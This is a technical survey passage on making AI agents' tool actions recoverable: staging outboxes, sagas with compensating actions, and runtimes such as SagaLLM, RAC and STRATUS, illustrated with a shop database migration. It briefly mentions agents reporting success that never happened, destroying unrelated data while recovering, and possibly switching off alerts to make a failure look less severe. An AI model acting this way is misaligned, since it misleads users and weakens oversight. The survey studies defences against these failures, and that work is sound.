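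They suggest two ways to get the needed information without a final commitment. A quote gives the agent the price without changing anything. A hold reserves the seat for a limited time, which is especially useful against interruptions because the hold expires by itself if the agent never returns. In the shop, the payment service might let the agent reserve 50 dollars on the owner's card and collect the money at the commit. The agent would then learn early if the card didn't work.

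Both remedies work only if the service supports them, and neither helps in a negotiation, where the agent can learn the other side's answer only by making a real offer. In such cases, the agent has to act before the task can commit and rely on compensation if the task fails.

### Acknowledgements that look like results

The reply to a queued call can also mislead the agent. The shop's agent might call the email tool, get a reply that looks like success, and tell the owner in its closing message that a confirmation email is in their inbox. If the task then aborts, the email never goes out. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a tool call that reports success without doing what the agent asked. A staged call fits that definition by design, unless the reply makes the delay clear.

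Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worst when their history falsely reported a success, which suggests that misunderstanding an acknowledgement could be harmful. An honest "queued" message might do less damage, though. Mohammadi and colleagues counted wrongly sent emails and successful tasks, but not agents that misunderstood an acknowledgement.

If an agent checks the owner's charges while its own charge is still in the outbox, it won't find it and may request the charge again, leaving two in the outbox. The harness can avoid this by including both real and waiting charges in the look-up results, and by giving a repeated request the same idempotency key.

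Harness designers can also keep records of intended actions separate from records of what happened. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), an outbox entry records only an intention, and the system treats the action as a fact once it has observed the provider's result. For the shop, the harness could send the closing message itself after the commit, when it has a record of what happened.

Another option is to refuse the call. *MemTX* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system for agents that share a memory. If an agent tries to issue a refund while the belief that justifies it is still a draft, the system blocks the call and gives the reason. The agent has to commit or abandon the draft before trying again. A refusal is harder to mistake for success, but the agent has to remember to come back to the call, which it won't do if it stops early.

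### Actions with the wrong label

Atomix can hold back an email only if the email tool is classed as irreversible. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In another test, wrong classes released 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials. Listing too little of the data a tool touches led to 66 violations in 200 trials, while listing too much caused none but can make agents wait unnecessarily.

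Developers can't simply copy the labels tools already have. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. It lets a tool's maker label the tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that only 12.9 percent had a usable label for whether they were destructive. The standard also has no label for how a harness can undo an action or hold it back.

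*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead proposes five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". Waghmare and Sufi assigned classes to 536 tools and could compare 481 of them with the standard labels. The two differed on 118 tools, and for 33 of those the standard labels implied less danger than the new classes did. It isn't clear which was right, because when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals.

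Even a documented undo can fail. Waghmare and Sufi tested several on small files and databases. Undoing a Git commit normally restored the earlier state, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions, it lost the record of the merge. Deleting a newly created table made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone else had added in the meantime.

Treating a tool as irreversible is safer when its effects are unknown, and Waghmare and Sufi's system does so by default. The agent then has to wait more often, or ask a person. Staging also can't hold back actions that never pass through it. Cordon either rejects tools whose effects it can't determine or records that they have crossed the boundary. An agent that can run arbitrary code with open network access could bypass the outbox.

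### A world that changes while the task waits

The longer a task stays staged, the more likely something relevant will change before it commits. A simple safeguard is to abort if the data has a new version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this safeguard on simulated infrastructure tasks, such as publishing a data snapshot that has passed its quality checks. Someone might change the snapshot's audit note, which doesn't matter, or mark the snapshot as having failed a check, which does.

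When the researchers forced a change just before the write, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe if nothing was checked at the moment of writing. Checking the version number prevented all of these but also blocked 80 percent of the writes that would have been harmless. Checking the conditions for a safe write, such as whether the snapshot still had its approval, prevented the same unsafe writes and blocked no harmless ones. But this check protects only against problems someone has thought of. In five further situations the conditions didn't cover, it let the unsafe write through every time.

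If copying a shop's database takes five minutes and a new order arrives every minute, a version check will abort every attempt to move. It would be better to check that the new database contains every order in the old one, and to add any missing orders while the shop is briefly closed.

The harness should also record the version number rather than rely on the model to copy it correctly. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. There were no unsafe writes when they used the number the software had recorded.

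### When the release stops halfway

Staging moves the risk of a half-finished task from the minutes or hours when the agent is working to the moment when the harness releases all the actions. Ordinary code can release them quickly and without changing the plan partway, but it can still crash between two actions.

Suppose the harness has charged the owner and the email service then permanently rejects the message. The harness can't correctly treat the task as committed, because the email is missing, or as aborted, because the charge remains. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software above the tools can prevent this when several actions are irreversible. The services would have to support something like two-phase commit, which most don't.

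Mohammadi and colleagues accept the same limit. Atomix retries a failed release a few times, then stops and records which actions it released and which it didn't. A person can work from that record, but the operation is still half-finished.

The order suggested earlier for the shop's transactions also limits the damage here. The reversible database changes go first, then the charge and the email, and the deletion follows weeks later. If the release stopped after the charge, the owner would have a working shop and a correct bill but no email. If it stopped before the charge, the fee would be unpaid, but the moving company could still collect it because the charge would still be in the outbox.

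## Sagas: undoing finished steps with compensating actions

When staging isn't possible, an agent has to let each step take effect immediately. It can organize such work as a saga, which is a sequence of separately committed steps, each with a compensating action to counteract it if a later step fails.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) dealt with databases in which long transactions held on to data and kept shorter, more common ones waiting. It proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones that could interleave with other work. The database system would guarantee that either every step completes or compensating actions make up for the part that ran.

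Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, state this guarantee as two permitted sequences. Let *T*₁ to *T*ₙ be the steps and *C*ᵢ the compensating action for *T*ᵢ. A saga that succeeds runs

*T*₁ *T*₂ … *T*ₙ

and a saga that fails after completing step *j*, where *j* is less than *n*, runs

*T*₁ … *T*ⱼ *C*ⱼ … *C*₁

Each step and each compensating action is a separate transaction. The last step needs no compensating action, because the saga is complete once that step commits.

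When the steps run across several services, a program that keeps running after the agent stops has to track the saga and run the compensating actions.

### What a saga gains over one long transaction

Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, compared the two approaches in DBOS, a workflow system built on PostgreSQL. They simulated a bicycle shop's checkout with four steps: reserving a bicycle, checking credit, taking payment and fulfilling the order. One version ran the whole checkout as a single transaction, and the other ran it as a saga with four commits.

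| Conditions | Saga, orders per second | Single transaction, orders per second | Single transactions aborted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker, demand spread evenly | 24.0 | 43.7 | 0% |
| 50 workers, demand spread evenly | 319.0 | 397.9 | 48.8% |
| 50 workers, some models more popular | 196.0 | 43.4 | 35.7% |
| 20 workers, demand highly concentrated, payment takes an extra second | 15.9 | 2.0 | 42.5% |

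The single transaction did better when orders rarely competed for the same bicycles, because one commit takes less work than four. With popular models and a slow payment step, the saga was about eight times as fast, and none of the sagas aborted. An agent's longer pauses between steps would probably widen the gap. The test counted completed orders but didn't measure what other programs read while a saga was unfinished, which is where sagas are weaker.

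### Save-points

A saga can recover backward by running its compensating actions, or forward by continuing from a save-point, where it stored enough information to restart. Before continuing from a save-point, it has to compensate for any steps it has completed since that point.

Suppose the shop's saga has a save-point after step 2, and the program running it crashes during step 4 before the shop's settings change. After a restart, the program refunds the fee, returns to the save-point and continues:

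*T*₁ *T*₂ *T*₃ *C*₃ *T*₃ *T*₄ *T*₅ *T*₆ *T*₇

The move succeeds, but the owner's bank statement shows a charge, a refund and another charge. A save-point after step 3 would have avoided this. Saved workflow records provide roughly the equivalent of a save-point after every step, so a crash doesn't require any compensation.

Save-points don't help if a step can never succeed. If the new database rejects the shop's connection every time, the saga has to undo its finished steps or find another way to proceed. Stonebraker and colleagues suggest specifying what to do if each step fails, such as retrying, undoing the workflow, asking a person or trying an alternate step. A retailer might try a second warehouse when the first is out of stock. In their experience, the normal sequence of steps makes up only 10 percent of such an application, and the rest is error handling.

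### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

Some steps can't be undone, but a saga can still include them if it does them late enough. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, describe transactions across several databases whose parts may be either compensatable or retriable. Their commit protocol avoids the waiting that a lost coordinator causes in two-phase commit. Other database research from the same year placed a pivot between the two groups. Modern guides, including Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, use all three terms:

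- A compensatable step has an action that counteracts it, such as a refund for a charge.
- A pivot step is the point of no return. If it fails, the saga undoes the steps before it. If it succeeds, the saga has to finish.
- A retriable step will eventually succeed if the saga repeats it often enough. Adding money to an account is normally retriable. Taking money out isn't, because the balance may stay too low.

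A saga can therefore contain only one step that is neither compensatable nor retriable. If there were two, the first might succeed and the second fail permanently, and the saga could then be neither undone nor completed.

Stonebraker and colleagues more strictly require an irreversible step to come last. An application with several such steps needs several workflows, each ending with one of them. For the shop, one workflow would end by deleting the old copy, and another would reopen the shop and email the owner. This would suit the shop poorly, because it would be closed between the two workflows, and something would still have to ensure that the second one started.

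### Undoing the shop's move

| Step | Kind | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new orders | Compensatable | Reopen the shop |
| 2. Copy 10,000 orders | Compensatable | Discard the new copy |
| 3. Charge 50 dollars | Compensatable | Refund 50 dollars |
| 4. Point the shop to the new database | Compensatable | Point it back to the old one |
| 5. Delete the old copy | Pivot | None |
| 6. Reopen the shop | Retriable | None needed |
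| 7. Email the owner | Retriable, if a repeat can't send a second email | None needed |

Step 5 is the sensible pivot because finishing after it takes only two easy steps. Undoing it would mean copying the orders back from the new database, which would be a second migration with the shop still closed and would preserve any mistakes in the first copy.

Suppose step 4 fails because the settings service rejects the change. The saga refunds the fee, discards the new copy and reopens the shop:

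*T*₁ *T*₂ *T*₃ *C*₃ *C*₂ *C*₁

If the request in step 4 times out instead, the shop might already point to the new database. The saga should then begin compensating with *C*₄, which points the shop back to the old database and does no harm if the shop already points there.

The reverse order matters. If the saga discarded the new copy before running *C*₄, the shop could be left pointing to a database that no longer exists. If it reopened the shop first, customers might place orders in the new copy, and the saga would then delete those orders. Only the refund could safely run at any time.

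Now suppose the first five steps succeed and step 6 fails. Running *C*₄ would point the shop to a deleted database. The saga has to repeat the request to reopen the shop until it works, and then send the email:

*T*₁ *T*₂ *T*₃ *T*₄ *T*₅ *T*₆ *T*₇

Failed attempts don't appear in the sequence because they have no effect. But calling a step retriable assumes that it will eventually succeed. If the agent's login has expired, retrying won't reopen the shop until a person renews the login. Before deleting the old copy, the saga should therefore check that the agent can still reopen the shop.

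### How the order of steps changes what is recoverable

The same seven steps can be much harder to recover from in a different order.

| Change to the plan | What goes wrong | What the saga can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old copy before pointing the shop to the new one | The settings service rejects the change | Only retry, with the shop closed |
| Charge the fee after the deletion | The bank declines the card | Finish the move and leave the fee unpaid |
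| Email the owner before pointing the shop to the new database | The settings service rejects the change | Undo the move and send a correction |
| Delete the old copy weeks after reopening | The new database turns out to be faulty | Go back, if it can also recover the new orders |

Deciding when to charge the card is difficult. If the charge comes first, a declined card stops the move before the shop closes, but any later failure before the pivot requires a refund. Charging just before the pivot reduces the number of failures that require a refund, but if the card is declined, all the copying has to be undone. A hold on the card would make this choice easier, if the payment service offers one.

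Delaying the deletion removes the most dangerous step from the saga, but it doesn't keep the move easy to undo for weeks. Once a customer places an order in the new database, pointing the shop back to the old one would lose that order, so reopening the shop becomes the pivot unless the compensating action also copies new orders back.

### What others can see before a saga ends

A saga gives up isolation. Its steps commit as they go, so other people and programs can see and act on changes that the saga may later counteract. Even steps of the same saga don't have to see the same consistent state, as Chrysanthis and Ramamritham point out. Microsoft lists three typical problems, all of which could affect the shop:

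- In a dirty read, a program uses a change from an unfinished saga. For example, bookkeeping software records the 50-dollar fee as an expense after step 3, and the saga then fails and refunds it.
- In a lost update, one change overwrites or misses another. A support worker might correct a delivery address in the old database after the agent has copied that order. The shop would then move to the new database with the wrong address.
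- In a nonrepeatable read, data changes between two steps that read it. The agent might count 10,000 orders before copying them, and then find only 9,800 in the old database before deleting it, because another program has archived 200.

Microsoft's guide also describes the standard countermeasures. The table applies them to the shop.

| Countermeasure | How the shop could use it |
|---|---|
| Semantic lock: mark data that an unfinished saga is using | Support software refuses to edit orders marked "being moved" |
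| Commutative updates: make changes that give the same result in any order | Programs add to or subtract from a stock count and never set it to a fixed number |
| Pessimistic view: make changes that others rely on in retriable steps | The bookkeeping entry waits until after step 5 |
| Reread values: check that data hasn't changed before acting on it | The agent compares the two databases again just before the deletion |
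| Version file: log operations and apply them in the right order | A refund that arrives before its charge waits for the charge |
| Choice by risk: use stronger protection for riskier changes | Ordinary steps use a saga, while steps 4 and 6 share a database transaction |

A semantic lock works only if other programs check it. Closing the shop similarly keeps customers from adding orders during the copying, but it doesn't stop the support worker. Like most locks, it also does harm for as long as the saga is stuck.

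### Counteracting a change without restoring the old state

A database rollback can restore old values because nobody else has built on the changes, but by the time a compensating action runs, other sagas may have done so. Suppose a bicycle shop has ten of one model. Saga A reserves one, leaving nine, and saga B reserves another, leaving eight. If A then fails and restores the old value of ten, it wipes out B's reservation. A has to add one to the current number instead, giving nine.

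In a harder example from Stonebraker and colleagues, an employee gets a 10 percent raise and then an unrelated 5-dollar raise before the first has to be undone. The two raises bring a salary of 1,000 dollars to 1,105. Dividing by 1.1 to undo the percentage gives 1,004.55 dollars, but the employee should have 1,005. The saga needs to record that the first raise was worth 100 dollars and subtract that amount.

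A saga may also need to record whom a change affected. If everyone in the toy department gets a raise and someone joins the department before the saga fails, the compensating action shouldn't cut the newcomer's pay.

Stonebraker and colleagues define a correct outcome as the one that would result from restoring everything to its state at the start of the failed workflow and then rerunning the other finished workflows. They acknowledge that compensation alone can't guarantee this, but argue that workflows made up only of increases and decreases, such as money transfers, can always be undone. This seems too strong, because if a saga credits 100 dollars to a customer's account and the customer spends it, the saga can't take the money back without allowing a negative balance.

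Some effects also remain after a successful compensation. According to the software architecture site arc42, these include audit records and intermediate states that others have already observed. If the shop's fee pushes the owner's account into overdraft, the refund doesn't cover the bank's penalty. A customer who found the shop closed may have bought elsewhere.

Some finished steps don't need to be undone, though. *Saga Pattern*, from the manual of workflow software maker Temporal, describes opening a customer account in four steps. If a later step fails, the saga removes the customer's address and other details but leaves the empty account record, because the record does no harm.

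### Making compensating actions safe to repeat

A compensating action may run more than once, because its reply can get lost. It may also run when the original step never happened. Temporal recommends registering each compensating action before its step starts. Otherwise, if the payment service charged the owner but the step failed before reporting success, the saga would have no refund registered.

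The refund therefore has to work in three situations:

- If the charge exists, it refunds the charge.
- If the saga has already refunded the charge, it does nothing.
- If no charge ever happened, it does nothing.

An idempotency key on the refund handles the second situation. The third is harder because a request that has timed out can still take effect later. Suppose the charge times out, the refund runs when there is nothing to refund, and the original charge then goes through. The saga has ended, and the owner has paid for a move that didn't happen. arc42 recommends testing for this by delivering a compensating message before the original one and checking that the final state is still correct.

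If the service tracks keys properly, the saga can resend the charge with its original key until it gets a definite answer, then refund the charge if it exists. Resending may create a charge that then has to be refunded, but it removes the uncertainty about whether one exists. A service could also let the saga cancel a key, so that a late request with that key has no effect.

### When a compensating action fails

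Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's formal definition requires that if a saga aborts after a step has committed, the compensating action for that step must commit. In practice, that action may fail or be delayed. The owner may have closed the card account, so the refund can't go through, or the settings service may be down for hours.

When a compensating action fails, the usual response is to keep retrying it and to alert a person if the failure looks permanent. Temporal advises against an overall time limit on the workflow because it could cut off the compensation. DBOS also retries failed compensating actions, and it records each one so that the remaining ones can still be identified if a crash interrupts the undoing.

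It is less clear what to do with the other compensating actions in the meantime. Temporal recommends logging the failure and continuing with the rest. This is right if the shop's refund fails, because the owner shouldn't have to wait for a 50-dollar refund before the shop reopens. But it would be a mistake if *C*₄ failed, because the saga would discard the new copy while the shop still pointed to it, then reopen the shop with no orders. Whoever writes the saga should state which compensating actions depend on others, and the saga should stop before any action that depends on one that failed.

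If a compensating action fails permanently, a person has to finish the job, using the saga's record of what remains to be undone.

### When a participant disappears

Developers can coordinate a saga in two ways. In orchestration, a central program, the orchestrator, sends each service commands and records the results. In choreography, the services react to each other's messages without a central program. For example, the payment service charges the fee when it receives "orders copied", then publishes "fee paid", which prompts the settings service to act.

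| What disappears | Orchestration | Choreography |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service, before the charge | The orchestrator gets no reply, so it retries or begins to compensate | The message waits in a queue until the service returns |
| The payment service, after the charge but before reporting it | The orchestrator repeats the request with the same key | "Fee paid" never goes out, and the saga stalls without an error |
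| The orchestrator | The saga stops until the orchestrator restarts and reads its saved record | Doesn't apply |

Choreography has no central program that can fail, but no service tracks the whole saga. In the second row, the copying service has finished its work, the settings service is waiting for a message, and the shop stays closed.

A transactional outbox prevents this stall. The payment service saves the charge and the outgoing message in one database transaction, and a separate process keeps trying to send the message. Unlike the outbox used in staging, this one doesn't hold back the charge itself. arc42 also recommends a time limit for each step and an alert based on the age of the oldest unfinished saga, which would catch stalls with other causes.

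Undoing a saga is also harder without an orchestrator. If every service reacts separately to a message that the move has failed, the copying service might delete the new database before the settings service has pointed the shop away from it. Developers can prevent this by making each compensating action wait for a message from the one before, but this creates a second chain of messages that can stall.

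Microsoft's guide recommends choreography for simple workflows with few services and orchestration for more complex ones. The shop's move has a pivot and a strict undo order, so an orchestrator suits it better, as long as it runs separately from the agent. SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation both adapt sagas to agents, whose steps may not be known in advance.

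## Compensation carried out by agents and their runtimes

A saga works only if somebody has written a compensating action for each step. A programmer could do this in advance for the shop's seven steps. But the agent might discover halfway through that the old database also holds the product photos, and copy those to a separate storage service. The saga would have no compensating action for that step because no programmer planned for it.

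Systems from 2025 and 2026 differ in how they divide the work of choosing and running compensating actions among the model, ordinary code and the people who write the tools.

### A model that writes its own saga

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that gives most of the work to the model. The model drafts a plan, a person approves it, and the system turns it into a saga. For example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne becomes five bookings, each with its own cancellation. If the train booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the earlier bookings in reverse order and then replans the affected part of the trip.

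In the published version, Chang and Geng contrast this with classical sagas, where programmers define the rollback beforehand. SagaLLM also has the model decide what to record and how the agents communicate. Because the model can lose track of information, the system stores the state of the bookings, a log of operations and a graph of which operations depend on which. Separate validation agents check the results against the task's constraints.

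Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, their own benchmark, and compared it with four models working alone. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and an accident at 1 p.m. triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan that had a driver leaving for the airport at 1:05, although he had arrived there at 12:40. A model that loses track of completed steps like this would also judge poorly which steps to undo.

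Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, while OpenAI's o1 found a workable but cruder schedule. The tests are case studies with no reported success rates. They involved only schedules, and rearranging a schedule is much easier than recovering a payment or a deleted row.

### A log of every call, and ordinary code to reverse it

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the agent free to choose its steps but move the undoing into ordinary code. Three of the four authors work for WSO2, a software vendor that has published the code. RAC works as follows:

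1. Before a tool runs, an interceptor adds the call to a persistent log and marks it as pending. If the call succeeds, the interceptor saves the result and marks the call as completed. If it fails, the interceptor passes it to a failure handler.
2. The failure handler retries the call if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it starts a rollback.
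3. The rollback uses the log to work out the order of the agent's actions and goes through them in reverse. For each action, it finds a compensating tool, fills in the inputs from the logged calls and runs the tool.
4. RAC adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

To undo a call to "book flight", RAC has to call "cancel flight" with the confirmation number from the booking. A developer can list such pairs of tools when setting up the agent, or the tool's maker can declare the pair in the tool's description, where every agent using the tool can find it. The MCP standard has no label for this, so Perera and colleagues propose an extra one that names the compensating tool, which has to be on the same server. If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a model to find one. It also uses a model to match up the inputs if nobody has specified them.

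### How RAC compared with SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent with no recovery system. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows their success rates, average times and average token counts on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks.

| Tasks | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82%, 52 s, 48,000 | 97%, 76 s, 80,000 | 97%, 50 s, 77,000 |
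| Retail | 90%, 28 s, 49,000 | 98%, 65 s, 71,000 | 100%, 22 s, 66,000 |
| Telecom | 45%, 16 s, 49,000 | 100%, 32 s, 100,000 | 99%, 58 s, 176,000 |

RAC was slower and used more tokens than SagaLLM on the telecom tasks, but it completed 99 percent of them itself, while SagaLLM completed only 2 percent. An agent could also succeed at a task by handing the customer over to a person.

The difference in time and token use was much larger on five planning problems from REALM-Bench. On a wedding problem, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. Perera and colleagues put RAC's advantage on complex problems at 1.5 to 8 times or more in both time and tokens. But the plain agent also solved all five problems in every run, often with fewer tokens than RAC, so these results provide little evidence about the value of a recovery system.

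Perera and colleagues therefore added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the hardest, an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. Each system had three attempts at each problem. This time the plain agent had instructions on how to recover from failures.

| Problem | Plain agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
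|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third flight booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM tended to get stuck in replanning. In an extra run on the permanent breakdown, with no limits set, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped.

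RAC's lead over the plain agent disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Both solved the two breakdown problems in every run, and neither ever solved the flight problem. The flight problem is the only one that requires undoing several completed actions, so it is the closest to a half-finished operation. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop from two successes to none to hallucination. That is plausible, because in most of their tests a model chose RAC's compensating actions, so undoing actions still depended on the model.

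The comparison may also understate SagaLLM's performance, because Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired themselves. The published code didn't run, and SagaLLM's developers didn't reply to a request for help.

### When there is nothing to undo a step with

If RAC can't find a compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects and moves on. This could be disastrous for the shop. Suppose the agent has deleted the old database, and the shop's software then keeps rejecting the request to reopen. RAC finds no alternative tool and starts a rollback:

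- It skips the deletion, because no tool can reverse it.
- It points the shop back to the old database, which no longer exists.
- It refunds the fee.
- It discards the new database, which holds the only copy of the orders.
- It tries to reopen the shop, which is the request that has been failing all along.

The deletion was the pivot step, after which the operation has to go forward. RAC's published rollback procedure doesn't recognize pivot steps and always undoes everything. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback would seldom help once retries and alternatives have failed. They also say RAC doesn't stop when it finds no compensating tool because many harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and an error each time would disrupt normal work. They leave better solutions, such as asking the user, for future work.

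A safer approach would be to have someone mark the tools that only read or print, and to treat any other tool without a compensating action as a possible pivot, much as Waghmare and Sufi's system does.

A wrong compensating action can do more harm than a missing one. To undo step 4, RAC has to call the settings tool again with the old database's address. RAC searches the log for inputs, but the old address is there only if the agent read it or the tool returned it. Otherwise the model may have to guess. To undo step 2, RAC has to delete a database. Declaring the pair in the tool's description identifies which tool to use but not which database to delete, so a confused model could name the wrong one. In AppWorld, agents have destroyed unrelated data while recovering from errors.

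RAC can also fail to undo an action that took effect but was logged as failed. WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* explains that the rollback applies to each action that executed successfully. If the 50-dollar charge goes through but the call times out, the log marks the charge as failed, and the owner may not get a refund.

WSO2 also acknowledges that RAC doesn't account for fees, such as those usually charged for cancelling a flight. For irreversible actions with serious effects, it advises keeping agents away from them or requiring a person's approval. RAC also can't respond to a mistake that raises no error. If an agent simply stops after deleting the old database, no tool has failed, so neither a retry nor a rollback begins.

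### Undoing a failed attempt in order to try again

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses undo for a different purpose, to let an agent try ambitious repairs. Its four agents detect failures in cloud services, diagnose them, attempt repairs and undo any repair that makes things worse. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, and STRATUS is supposed to be able to reverse any plan the repair agent tries.

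The system measures how bad a state *s* is by its severity:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive. A complete outage, written ⊥, has infinite severity.

Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most 20 commands. If it starts in state *s* and ends in state *s′*, STRATUS applies this rule:

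commit if *s′* ≠ ⊥ and μ(*s′*) ≤ μ(*s*); otherwise undo the attempt and return to *s*

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. If the severity is *b* when STRATUS first detects the failure, then μ(*s*) ≤ *b* in every state *s* between transactions. This holds because reading doesn't change the severity, a committed repair can't raise it, and an undone repair returns it to its previous value. The guarantee requires that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly.

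In one example, the repair agent shuts down a service, installs an update and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 22 during the shutdown but ends at 11, so STRATUS commits the changes. In another, the update is faulty and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the attempt and severity returns to 15.

To make undo possible, STRATUS rejects any action it can't reverse or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This is the opposite of RAC's default, and it would protect the shop, because STRATUS would keep the old database or refuse to delete it. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected component's state on a stack. To reverse changes, the undo agent works back through the stack mechanically. Cloud platforms suit this method because they can often restore a component from a saved description of its state. Chen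 and colleagues concede that the method doesn't cover everything, particularly interactions with outside services.

They tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s | 0.16 dollars |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | 0.93 dollars |
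| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s | 0.88 dollars |

Retrying without undo barely helped, probably because each failed attempt left the service in a worse state for the next one. With undo, STRATUS solved 69 percent of the problems, three times as many as without it, and took less time on average. The best competing agent solved 46 percent of the same problems.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9 percent. This result is less convincing because in eight of the problems, STRATUS took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when the affected component restarted. A real hardware defect or wrong setting would have survived the restart.

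The no-regression rule also depends on how well severity is measured. If no alert counts missing orders, a repair that loses 4,000 of them can pass. A repair that changes many things but leaves severity at 15 also passes, even if it is half-finished. The guarantee doesn't apply during a transaction, so if STRATUS itself stopped while the service was shut down, severity would stay at 22.

### Undoing one part while keeping the rest

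RAC undoes everything, which is wasteful if only one early step was wrong. But undoing a single step can invalidate later work. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that looks up three people's calendars, proposes meeting times and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to have been out of date, the assistant can easily repeat the look-up, but the invitations still name a time that may no longer be available.

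DART allows such a local rollback only if it can identify which part of the task failed and has a saved checkpoint for that part. The rollback must not spread to unrelated work or cross an effect that the developers have marked as impossible to undo. No committed later step may have used the output that the rollback would discard. If any of these conditions fails, DART blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task.

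In an audit of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues found that none of the rollbacks were unsafe and none of the blocks were unnecessary. In one test, an agent had already submitted a schedule when an error occurred. DART recovered by repeating one action, while rerunning the task meant repeating 29. The built-in checkpoints of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, failed in a comparable case.

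These results depend on people reviewing the boundaries between parts of the task beforehand, so DART doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen steps. Yang and colleagues say its fallback of running the whole task again is always safe, but it would charge the shop's owner a second time unless the charge used the original idempotency key.

*Mnemosyne*, later work by SagaLLM's developers, takes a similar approach. A model can propose a repair, but only ordinary code can approve it. The code rejects a compensating action if other work still depends on the step being undone, as when a refund would cancel a reservation for goods that have partly shipped. Four models proposed 40 repairs in the middle of simulated tasks, and the code accepted 24 and rejected 16. No invalid repair got through, although the code can only enforce rules that someone has written.

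*Mnemosyne* has a rule that a repair may not remove the evidence that prompted it unless the underlying problem is gone. The same rule would be useful for STRATUS. Without it, an agent could make a failure appear less severe by switching off its alerts.

### Writing the undo next to the step

Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other companies, offers a commercial service with saga-style undo. Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows* (2026) announced the feature in June. Developers write each step of a workflow as code and can attach a rollback handler, which is code that counteracts the step. If the workflow fails, the service runs the handlers in reverse order of when their steps started.

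Cloudflare Workflows covers a case that RAC can miss, in which the failed step itself needs undoing. *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, by Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, gives the example of a payment service that charges a card but then fails to return the charge's number. Workflows therefore runs the failed step's rollback handler too. The handler may receive no result from the step, so it has to check whether there is anything to refund.

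If a handler still fails after its retries, the service doesn't run the remaining handlers, whereas Temporal recommends continuing. A failed refund would therefore leave the shop closed until somebody finished the undo by hand. That person would need to act fairly soon, because Cloudflare by default keeps the records of failed workflows for seven days on new paid projects and three days on free ones, according to its *Changelog*.

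Cloudflare's service doesn't detect a pivot step on its own either. If reopening the shop failed permanently, the service would run the handler that discards the new database. The developer can prevent this by having that handler check whether the old database still exists.

An agent can also write the workflow itself. Cloudflare has released a library that lets agents generate multistep plans while they work and run them on the same service. When the agent decides to copy the product photos, it could also write the handler that undoes the copying, because it probably knows most about how to undo it at that point. The handler would still need checking, because the model that writes it can make the same mistakes as one that chooses a compensating action later. Cloudflare hasn't published measurements of how often agents write handlers correctly.

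### If the agent dies during the undo

Suppose the shop's rollback has refunded the fee but hasn't yet reopened the shop when the model becomes unreachable or the process running the rollback dies.

| System | The model becomes unreachable | The process running the undo dies |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | It may be able to run cancellations already in the plan, but it can't replan | The stored records could allow a restart, though the tests didn't include one |
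| RAC | The undo continues if developers have specified the tools and inputs, and otherwise gets stuck | The undo stops, and the log shows which actions remain |
| STRATUS | The undo agent can probably continue, since it follows the stack mechanically | The service stays partly repaired, because the guarantee assumes that the undo finishes |
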